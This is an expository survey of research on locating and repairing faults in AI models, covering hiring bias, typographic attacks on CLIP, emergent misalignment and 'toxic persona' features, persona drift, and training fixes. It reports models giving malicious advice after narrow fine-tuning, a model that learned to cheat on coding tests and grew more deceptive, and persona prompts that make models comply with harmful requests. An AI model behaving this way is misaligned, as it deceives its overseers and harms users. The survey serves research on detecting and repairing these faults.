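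Wherever the added details caused bias, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's text about diversity, which suggests that text was not the main cause. Commercial models showed no bias when asked to explain their reasoning first, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce some by adding a sentence.

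The researchers' own repair changes the activations of the four open-weight models. Like the removal of directions for character traits, it starts from the difference between two averages. They recorded activations on short, artificial decision scenarios with applicants of different races or genders, and calculated the average for each group. They divided the difference by how much each activation normally varies, then scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender at every layer. The intervention is

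h' = h − (h·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Removing a direction entirely, as in the earlier formula, would set b to zero.

Suppose one group's activations average 5 along u and the other's average 3, so the midpoint b is 4. If an applicant's resume produces a value of 4.8, moving it to the midpoint changes it by 0.8. Complete removal would move it to 0, far outside the range that later layers normally receive. This may be why complete removal left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers in the researchers' first experiments, while moving activations to the midpoint did not.

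Karvonen and Marks applied the change at every token and every layer. The remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from artificial scenarios but worked on real resumes with long company descriptions, a harder test than was used for most of the repairs described so far. They cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models, which cut bias by about half and generalized poorly to other prompts.

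The side effects varied by model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
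| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting the bias. This is hard to believe for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points after the intervention. If the acceptance rates of two equal-sized groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one increases the overall rate by only 6 points. The intervention probably also made the model more lenient toward everyone. With the simple prompts, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

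To test whether models would infer race from other evidence, the researchers replaced the names on the resumes with membership in a college's alumni network. Some resumes mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. The intervention greatly reduced this preference, even though the directions came from scenarios that didn't mention these colleges.

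Changing a model's internal representation of race has an advantage over deleting names from resumes. If the model converts different clues into the same representation, one change can neutralize them all. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also conveys other things, such as prestige, but if prestige had caused the preference, a change along the race direction should have had little effect on it. The experiment covered only one kind of clue, and information about race that lies outside the chosen direction could still influence a decision.

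### Text that misleads image models

CLIP is a family of models that match images with descriptions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a list of labels and picks the closest match. Because CLIP also reads text in images, someone can make it mislabel a banana by attaching a note that says "firearm". Researchers had already known about these typographic attacks since 2021.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads responsible. CLIP divides an image into patches, with one token for each, and has an extra token that collects a summary of the whole image. Probes on the summary token showed that information about the object builds up gradually, while the written word becomes readable only in the second half of the model. The researchers then gave each head a score based on 10,000 photos to which they had added text in a known place:

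score = sum over all photos of (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

A few heads scored far above the rest. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head also paid more attention to ordinary photos with watermarks or copyright notices, so it wasn't just responding to how the researchers had added text. When the researchers shifted the selected heads' attention away from the image patches, the attacks became less effective.

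The researchers went down the ranking and kept a head on the list to disable only if ablating it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 1 percentage point or ten heads in a row had failed to help. The final lists contained between 8 and 29 heads, at most about 10% of any model's total. The ablation stops these heads from writing to the summary token but still lets them write to the patch tokens.

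The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photos from 100 categories, after the researchers added a wrong text label to each photo. In the last column, a separate program found the text and blurred it before CLIP processed the image.

| CLIP model, from smallest to largest | No defense | Heads ablated | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
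| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Ablation recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on the same photos without added text. But blurring did better in every model and was just as harmless to ordinary images. Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring requires extra computation for every image, while ablation requires none once they have chosen the heads. This is a fair argument for ablation where speed matters, but blurring is simpler, requires no knowledge of attention heads, and is the better choice where accuracy matters more.

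The researchers also compared their ablation method with Defense-Prefix, a trained defense, on photos of real handwritten notes. In ViT-L, ablation scored higher on two of the three collections (71.0% vs. 62.2% and 76.4% vs. 71.8%), but Defense-Prefix scored higher on the third (82.8% vs. 60.6%).

Ablation also helped a CLIP-based model that diagnoses skin lesions. Misleading text lowered the model's accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating attention heads raised it to 81.4%. The researchers had used a different collection of lesion images to choose the heads, so the repair carried over to new data. On two harder collections, ablation recovered only 5 to 7 percentage points.

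The main side effect, which is intentional, is that the repaired models recognized written words much less well, with losses of 8 to 30 points. This makes them unsuitable for any task that involves reading.

Here, the model can't infer the removed cue from the rest of the image, because a photo of a banana contains no other hint that someone wrote "firearm" on it. But the image patches still carry the text, and systems such as LLaVA, which combine an image model with a language model, use the patches directly. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that their defense may therefore help less in such systems. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around it, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimize written text. An attacker could still try many fonts, sizes and positions and keep the ones that work.

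It is also unclear how well the search for heads works in larger models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) states that ranking heads by attention becomes noisier in deeper models and proposes a method that doesn't need labeled data. Hufe and colleagues found the weakest recovery in ViT-G, the second-largest model, but the largest model did about as well as the smaller ones.

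### Looking for cues that no one suspects

The fixes for hiring and for misleading text both started with a cue that someone had already named. Someone has to decide to compare applicants by race to find the race direction, so Karvonen and Marks's method can't reveal that a model also penalizes, say, applicants with employment gaps.

Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations of its decisions did not reveal even the cues that researchers already knew about. The model changed its decision on 63 resumes when the researchers changed only the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted a resume from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same resume from "Todd Baker". It mentioned the applicant's military background and the resume's format in both explanations, but treated them as reasons for rejection only for Baker.

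Karvonen and Marks also explored whether a model's features could be used to predict bias before it appeared. They used attribution to rank SAE features by their influence on the decision in simple tests, where the models seemed unbiased. Models with more race- or gender-related features near the top of the ranking tended to become more biased once the prompts were realistic. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

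Even this search counted only features related to race and gender. Finding an unsuspected cue would mean reading all the influential features, as Marks and colleagues did for 67 of them, and recognizing one that doesn't belong. For the pneumonia model, that took only the basic medical knowledge that asthma is bad for the lungs. A cue that looks reasonable but is wrong would be much harder to spot.

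## Suppressing unwanted character traits

Relying on race or gender makes a model worse at one kind of decision, but a change in its character can affect almost anything it writes. Training can cause such a change by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings.

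The flawed code can't be the whole explanation. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate also depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Rates from studies with different questions and graders therefore aren't comparable.

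### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Researchers at OpenAI found that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

They looked for the cause by comparing models before and after this kind of training:

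1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed.
3. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the original model with each one, adding the feature's direction at every token.
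4. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and then subtracted those features in the misaligned models.

The most effective feature was the one with the tenth-largest increase. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers chose the features and measured these effects on the same 44 prompts, so the effects may be weaker on other prompts.

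Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it is first trained on. When developers fine-tune it on bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is an easy way to make the examples more probable. That character also recommends crimes, so the model starts recommending them too.

Several of the other ten features relate to sarcasm, and they affect behavior differently. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature led to factual errors. Emergent misalignment is therefore probably a mixture of traits that depends on the training data.

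### Repairing the model with good examples

Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on correct answers. They used 35 training steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, although they report 120. After training on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, which the researchers describe as a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though the model had become misaligned through training on code.

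This repair was ordinary fine-tuning, which anyone who knew that the model had learned from bad examples could have tried without finding the toxic persona feature. The feature was more useful as a warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

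The repair was also less complete on a broader set of tests. Some kinds of bad behavior hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

Later studies of retraining had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining reduced misalignment across many tasks, including ones it hadn't covered. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that one round of retraining on harmless examples lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8 in a model that handles images and text, while steering helped less.

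A developer may also be able to avoid the problem by stopping fine-tuning sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, as they were fine-tuned on insecure code. In the seven runs where misalignment emerged, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. Stopping early requires repeated testing for misalignment but no knowledge of the model's internal features, so it is an important baseline for repairs that rely on such knowledge.

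### Features that cause misalignment and features that prevent it

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a study of the features that had become *less* active. The feature whose activity fell most normally responds to explanatory writing and to the marker that opens each of the assistant's answers. Raising its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1%. Every other feature that repaired the models made them less coherent. The study doesn't report the effect on other abilities.

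Lowering many of the features that worked best for repair caused only limited misalignment in the original model. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

Comparing activations requires two versions of a model, one with the problem and one without. It can also miss the cause, because the features that change most need not be the ones responsible for the bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore worked with pairs of answers, one good and one bad, that a single model had given to the same prompt. For each answer, they estimated a feature's contribution at each token of the prompt as

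contribution ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

- d is the feature's direction.
- a is the model's activation at the token, and ā is its average over many prompts.
- g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable.

If g·d is −0.5 and the activation is 2 above average along d, the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1, making the answer less probable. Subtracting the feature's contribution to the good answer from its contribution to the bad one removes much of what the two answers have in common.

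They applied this method to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes inappropriately validated a user's beliefs. In both cases, the 100 features ranked highest by attribution included more that could increase or decrease the behavior than the 100 ranked highest by change in activation.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". Steering toward it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. These figures measure how strongly the feature causes the behaviors, which does not necessarily indicate how useful it is for fixing them.

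In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17% to 35% of responses misaligned. They then compared these models' sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with those of models trained on good answers, and picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading the features' descriptions.

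Amplifying a feature for "harmful jailbreak personas" in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, a higher rate than fine-tuning had produced. Most of the features chosen for their meaning had far less effect, but choosing this way still worked better than choosing at random. In the three models where the researchers ran a control, the chosen features produced an average of 2% to 5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.2% or less for random features.

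In the misaligned Gemma 2 9B, lowering a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment to nearly 1%. But lowering the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 7B did not reliably repair those models. This is likely because a model can become misaligned in several ways, and lowering a feature helps only if fine-tuning made use of it. Similarly, some attention heads for closing parentheses affected the answer but were bad ones to amplify.

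### Whether one direction works across models

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a single direction behind emergent misalignment by taking the difference between average activations, without using an SAE. They then ablated this direction to reduce misalignment. Models trained on different bad datasets had similar directions, and one model's direction could be used to repair another. If this held generally, a developer could find the direction once and reuse it.

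In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that ablating a direction taken from another version of a model can increase misalignment. They trained Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating a direction from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

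Comparing the directions helps explain why the second one didn't work as a repair. Li and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, close to what Soligo and colleagues had reported for their models. The average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

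Part of the difference comes from the format of the data. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice without changing the content, misalignment after training fell by an average of 52.5%. The shared direction may therefore be typical of models trained on conversational advice rather than of misaligned models in general.

This still doesn't explain why ablating the wrong direction made the model worse. The ablation may have removed something that was restraining the bad behavior, or it may have just disrupted the model. Ablating a random direction would help tell which.

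Transfer between model families is also uneven. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four families and found asymmetric results, so transfer that works from one family to another may not work in reverse.

A direction for one good trait may not be enough either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applied an honesty direction, taken from the original Llama 3.3 70B, to a version trained on risky financial advice:

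| Llama 3.3 70B | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| Trained on risky advice | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Steered, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Steered, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Steering made the misaligned model more honest than the original model, but it removed at most about half of the misalignment, and an honest model can still give harmful advice.

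### Preventing the change during training

Two other approaches intervene during fine-tuning. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues calculated a direction for a trait such as "evil" by comparing activations under system prompts that asked for opposite traits. They then steered the model *toward* the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stopped steering afterwards.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's activation along the evil direction is normally 0, and the bad examples are easiest to predict when it is 4. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced something close to 4. If the researchers add 4 themselves, the weights don't need to change as much. When the researchers stop adding it, the activation returns to roughly 0.

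Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with concept ablation fine-tuning. They removed the unwanted concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model couldn't use the concept to fit the training examples.

Nadaf tested a similar method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, he had the model process the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the prompts described the speaker.

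When he removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so the drop was not caused by the model becoming incoherent.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data. This matters little if the behavior is bad advice, but developers usually fine-tune a model to teach it something. The random control shows that the choice of directions mattered, but the method may have prevented misalignment by preventing much of the learning. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, but none removed the misaligned disposition.

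Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to keep the narrow lesson while blocking the broader change. They compared SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after training on bad financial advice. They chose 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model when steered one way and reduce it in the misaligned model when steered the other way. They then trained the original model again with a penalty:

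loss = (error on training examples) + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training, and z₀ is its activation in an unchanged copy of the model. If z₀ is 2, the penalty is 3² = 9 when z rises to 5 and zero when z falls to 1. For features that become less active in misaligned models, the formula penalizes decreases instead.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A much stronger one lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the one with the penalty worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed close to its original level.

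Penalizing the same 20 features also worked when the researchers trained the model on bad advice or flawed code in other areas. Across six areas, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model became about 4% less likely to produce the bad advice or code it was trained to produce. This is a demanding test because learning to produce bad advice or code in one area conflicts with behaving well elsewhere. Penalizing random features didn't give the same protection.

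Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with the method from *Persona Vectors*, with steering after training, and with two methods that don't require a diagnosis. One of these adds an explicit request for the bad behavior to the training prompts, and the other penalizes any departure from the original model's output. BLOCK-EM consistently preserved more of the trained behavior for a given reduction in misalignment. The researchers were testing their own method, though, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

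Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even with a strong penalty and the later layers frozen. Replacing the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model eliminated it again, so the problem was already present by that layer. A new search at that layer found other features that could steer the behavior, and penalizing these along with the first set kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned another way to fit the bad examples, which training still rewarded because they remained in the data.

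### Keeping a model in its default character

A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without further training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and recorded its average activations in each. They subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close it is to its default character.

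Other AI models played the user in long conversations with the tested models. The tested models stayed close to their default character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Models that drifted further were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone didn't determine behavior. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon persona led to many harmful answers.

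To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when the activation falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 3 and h·v is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises h·v to 3. If h·v is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. This makes capping gentler than ordinary steering, which would also push activations that were already normal. The researchers had to apply capping at eight layers at once in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

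The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so more than a quarter would still work after a reduction of this size. The researchers also used these results to choose the layers and threshold, which may make the trade-off look better than it would on new prompts.

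They then replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that it was conscious and dismissed the concerns of the user's family. With capping, it responded more cautiously and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another, Llama had failed to recognize that a user was in crisis, but did so with capping. These examples are encouraging, but they are few, and the users were simulated or played by researchers.

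### Models built to have a known fault

The models in the Assistant Axis study drifted on their own, but researchers had deliberately misaligned most of the others. They knew which training data had caused the problem before they looked for features. Wang and colleagues point out that this made their search easier in several ways:

- They had copies of the model from before and after the harmful training.
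- The training was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes.
- They already had prompts that produced the bad behavior, and a grader could easily recognize it.

A developer who suspects a fault in a finished product may have none of these advantages. Attribution doesn't require a second model, but it still requires examples of the bad behavior, which a model that hides its faults might not produce.

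Wang and colleagues ran part of the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that draw out misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that changed most. Someone reading descriptions of those features might have been suspicious, but the researchers did not test whether they could identify the harmful ones without already knowing what behavior to look for.

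The evidence on commercial models is also limited. OpenAI steered versions of GPT-4o that its own researchers had misaligned. The 2026 steering and training-time repairs were tested on open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model and that using capping in a real product remains an open problem.

One of OpenAI's experiments involved a more realistic fault. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which also made it more deceptive in other situations. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. This activity was a sign of a problem that the test had missed, although they didn't report using the feature to repair the model.

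## Changing the training, the architecture or the input after a diagnosis

Some of the repairs for character traits were made during fine-tuning, but they still acted on the directions or features that researchers had located. Researchers can also respond to a diagnosis by changing something else, such as adding a training objective, introducing a new kind of token or rewording the prompt. These fixes are often easier to use because nobody has to adjust activations while the model runs. But it can be harder to tell whether they worked because of the diagnosis, since a change in training or prompting can help for many reasons.

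### A running sum for multiplication

Multiplying long numbers involves carries, like long addition, but also many products of digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. It got less than 1% of the answers right, and a 12-layer model did no better.

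The small model reached 100% with implicit chain of thought training. The training examples include written steps at first, and the researchers remove a few more steps each round until only the problem and the answer remain. They compared this model with the failing one to find out what the failing one lacked.

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a running sum:

running sum = (products of digits that belong in this column) + (carry from the previous column)

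The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34:

- Units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0.
- Tens: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4.

The answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns depend on many more products. The fourth digit from the right depends on 10 of the 16 products, directly or through carries.

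When the researchers changed one digit of a problem, the middle digits of the failing model's answer didn't change as they should have. Probes also predicted the running sum much less accurately from its activations than from the successful model's. In the successful model, heads in the first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier token, where heads in the second layer could retrieve it. The failing model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned four in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but nearly every answer contained a mistake.

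Bai and colleagues then trained the small model without any written steps but with an additional objective:

loss = (error on the answer) + λ × (average squared error in predicting the running sum)

Linear predictors estimate the running sum for each digit from the output of two second-layer heads, and training penalizes their squared error. With this change, the two-layer model got 99% of the answers right. Its attention patterns resembled those of the successful model, although one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

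The fix follows closely from the diagnosis, because a different diagnosis of what was missing would have led to a different training objective. But the objective also gives the model a correct intermediate result for every digit, which might help even if the diagnosis was wrong in its details. Training the model to predict some other quantity, such as the carries alone, would have been a useful control. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is specific to this task. Since implicit chain of thought had already solved the problem, the experiment is more valuable as a test of the diagnosis than as a way to teach multiplication.

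*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single row, which puts related digits far apart. If the products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is compatible with the finding that an ordinary transformer fails because it doesn't connect distant digits, but it suggests changing the format instead of the training. That change would suit a program built for multiplication better than a language model that reads text in sequence.

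### Letting the located parts learn faster

The running-sum objective works for one kind of problem. A more general approach uses the diagnosis to set how much each part of a model changes during fine-tuning. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used attribution to find the connections that matter when models solve expressions such as (523 − 54) + 172 without writing out the steps. The top 1% of connections recovered an average of 85% of the full model's performance.

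In their method, causal-effect-driven fine-tuning (CEDF), parts with larger effects learn faster:

learning rate of a part = base rate × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s is the part's estimated effect on the answer. If effects range from 0 to 10, a part with an effect of 10 learns at the full base rate, one with an effect of 5 learns at half that rate, and one with an effect of 0 doesn't change.

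The researchers trained models on expressions with two or three operations and tested them on longer ones. All numbers, including the answers, were from 0 to 9, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Method | Four operations | Five | Six | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning every part at the same rate | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
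| Fine-tuning only the located parts | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| CEDF | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

CEDF's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning varied between models. With seven operations, it was 11 percentage points in this model but only 3 to 5 points in four others with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With four operations, it was 9 points in this model and between 4 and 19 points in the others, where the largest advantage was in Llama 3.2 3B.

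CEDF's gains might come from gentler training rather than from the diagnosis, since no part learns faster than the base rate and most learn more slowly. Gentler training clearly matters at high rates. With the base rate doubled, ordinary fine-tuning fell to 12% accuracy on four operations, while CEDF still reached 69%. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because cutting the rate for ordinary fine-tuning to a fifth left its accuracy at 73% on four operations and 25% on seven. Assigning the same set of learning rates to parts at random would show how much the diagnosis contributed. Li and colleagues also report no test of how fine-tuning affected the models' other abilities.

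### Penalizing features for the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes insert text in a language the user didn't ask for, such as a few Chinese words in an English answer. This is called unexpected code-switching. DeepSeek noticed it in its reasoning model R1 and responded by rewarding answers that stayed in one language, which didn't require knowing the cause. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with SAEs and used what they found to change the training.

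To identify features for a particular language, researchers subtracted each feature's average activation on text in other languages from its average on text in that language. The value of a model's Chinese feature gradually rose before the model switched to Chinese. Subtracting this feature from the last layer's output at the token just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature made little difference.

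This shows that the feature influences the switch, but not why the feature's activation rises. A feature at the last layer may do little more than make Chinese words more probable. The multiplication feature in Llama's last transcoder had the same limitation.

The training method penalizes the feature when it is unusually high on text in any other language:

loss = (error on training examples) + λ × Σ max(0, f − α)

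- f is the feature's raw value, before the SAE sets negative values to zero.
- α is the feature's average raw value for the language of the text.

If the threshold α is −1, a raw value of 2 adds a penalty of 3, and a raw value of −2 adds none. When the researchers used the average as the threshold in Gemma 2 2B, the share of answers with unexpected Russian fell from 0.57% to 0.22%. When they used zero, it rose to 0.90%.

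They compared SASFT with two methods that don't use features. One adds reinforcement learning that rewards the model for staying in the right language. The other penalizes the model during fine-tuning for assigning probability to tokens from the unwanted language. The table shows how many answers contained unexpected Chinese after training on the larger of two datasets.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Language reward | Token penalty | SASFT |
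|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16% | 0.52% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

Across five models, three languages and two datasets, SASFT cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. It beat the token penalty in all 30 and the language reward in 28. The comparison with the token penalty is more informative because that method also discourages the unwanted language, but acts on the output instead of the features. SASFT's consistent advantage over it suggests that using the features helps, although the difference for Chinese in Qwen3 8B was very small.

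The fault was rare to begin with. In Qwen3 1.7B, its rate fell from 0.81% to 0.22%, or about 59 fewer faulty answers in 10,000. That would still matter to a developer with millions of users, but even a small side effect on ordinary answers could outweigh the benefit.

On tests of knowledge, coding, translation, reasoning and math, SASFT's scores ranged from 2.9 points below those of ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1 points above. The other two methods also produced gains and losses of several points, so much of this variation may be chance. SASFT could also make the model avoid Chinese when the user wants it, for example when an English answer should quote a Chinese phrase. A test of such requests would be more informative than general benchmarks.

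### Repairs in Qwen's own training

Some members of Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models, also worked on SASFT. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for seven Qwen models and described several ways to use them in development, including SASFT. This brings the method closer to production than most of the earlier repairs. But the team tested its training methods on base models and on models it had prepared for the experiments, so the results don't show that anyone corrected a model already in use.

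One fault they studied is endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same text. To find the responsible features, they compared each repeated token's first appearance in an answer with its last and looked for features that were much more active at the last. Using the same token both times ruled out differences that came from the token itself. Suppressing these features made repetition less common, and amplifying them made the model repeat itself.

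The researchers decided against penalizing the features during training, the method used in SASFT, because it could have damaged useful repetition. The same features were active when Qwen3 8B repeated a question because the user had asked it to, and when it copied the options of a multiple-choice question.

They used the features to create bad examples instead. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. Endless repetition is so rare that ordinary training seldom gets a chance to discourage it. The procedure changes one answer in each group:

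1. The model writes all but one of the answers normally.
2. For the remaining answer, the researchers amplify the repetition features, which usually makes the model repeat itself.
3. The reward model scores all the answers, and training makes the repetitive one less likely.

The researchers first tried using features to produce better answers for the model to imitate. That failed because steering couldn't make the model reason correctly and sometimes made the text less fluent. They then used features to produce bad answers for the model to learn to avoid, where poor fluency doesn't matter.

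The correction was tested on about 10,000 prompts not used for training. In Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, repetition dropped sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. Scores on a multilingual math test rose by 2 to 6 points, but scores for following instructions fell by 1 to 2 points.

A simpler control would have created the bad examples without features, by copying one sentence of a normal answer over and over. Steering may work better because the model produces the repetition itself, but the experiment doesn't test this. The diagnosis was still useful because it gave the researchers a reason to reject the direct penalty before trying it.

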